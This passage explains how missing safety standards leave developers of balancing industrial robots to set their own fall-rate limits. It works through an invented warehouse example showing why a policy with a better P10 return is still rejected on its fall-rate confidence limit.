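Developers of robots that balance actively may not find a tolerable fall rate in the main safety standards, which were written for other machines. The British standards body BSI has published a proposal for a new standard that explains what the existing ones leave out. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes balancing robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings.

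The new standard is ISO 25785-1, which was still a committee draft in mid-2026. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. An emergency stop that cuts the power can therefore make the robot fall. The draft applies to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict access, not to homes or shops. According to ISO's summary, the standard will include requirements for all significant hazards, but the summary gives no maximum fall rate.

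ASTM International's *Proposed ASTM Standard Supports Stability Performance of Legged Robots* also announces a proposed procedure for measuring how well a legged robot stays upright when disturbed. Bowen Weng, co-author of the G1 study, speaks for the proposal. A shared procedure would make fall rates from different manufacturers comparable, but someone would still have to decide which rate is low enough.

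Prather and Keller's report, from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, calls stability the critical bottleneck for humanoids. It proposes that ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather describes the report as a roadmap rather than a standard and says it calls for new tests of stability and fall behaviour. China's industry ministry has proposed at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including some for testing and safety governance, according to *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (People's Daily Online, 2026). For now, the developer and the operator have to set and justify their own safety threshold.

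### A better P10 and a rejected robot

Suppose a warehouse wants a walking robot to carry boxes along an aisle that people also use. The figures are invented. The robot will make 100 trips a day, with a person within reach on 1% of them. The operator will accept one fall near a person every 1000 days. That allows one fall in 1000 trips, or 0.1%, if falls are no more likely when people are around. (They may well be, since people make a robot stop and turn suddenly.)

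The developer tests the current policy and a new one on the same 1000 simulated trips, with loads and floors in the proportions expected in the warehouse. Each trip also gets a speeding score, with a limit of 25 for the worst 10% of trips. The plan, fixed in advance, requires the 95% upper confidence limit on the fall rate to be at most 0.1%.

| Result of 1000 trips | Requirement | Current policy | New policy |
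|---|---|---|---|
| P10 of return | None | 350 | 2700 |
| Speeding cost, worst 10% | At most 25 | 9 | 17 |
| Falls | None | 140 | 40 |
| 95% upper limit on fall rate | At most 0.1% | 16% | 5.2% |

The gain of 2350 at P10 is real. The returns in the 95% interval for P10 all come from falls under the current policy, while those in the new policy's interval all come from completed trips. The new policy also stays within the speeding budget.

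But it falls on 4% of trips, which means four falls a day and about one near a person every 25 days. Even the 95% lower confidence limit on its fall rate, 3%, is thirty times what the operator will accept. P10 is the return from a completed walk whether the fall rate is 4% or 0.001%.

A test of which policy is better wouldn't help either. Vincent and colleagues recommend a separate limit for each policy because a comparison can give the same result for two bad policies as for two good ones. The odds of a fall are about 3.9 times as high with the current policy as with the new one, but fall rates of 0.39% and 0.1% would give the same ratio.

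So the operator rejects the new policy for this aisle. The developer then notices that all 40 falls happened with the heaviest load, which made up 250 of the trips, and proposes carrying only lighter boxes. The other 750 trips had no falls, but that only puts an upper limit of 0.4% on the fall rate, four times the allowed 0.1%. The developer also chose the lighter loads after seeing the results, so the proposal needs new trips with new seeds. The policy would have to complete 2995 of them without a fall to meet the 0.1% limit. A guided search for failures should come first, since it might find a fall with a light load in far fewer episodes.

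If the robot passes with the lighter loads, it can move to a trial on the real floor with people kept out of the aisle. At 100 trips a day per robot, 2995 trips would take one robot 30 days or ten robots three days. To accept one fall during the trial, the operator must plan for about 4750 trips from the start. Adding the extra trips only after a fall would give the robot a second chance to pass, so the limit would no longer have 95% confidence.
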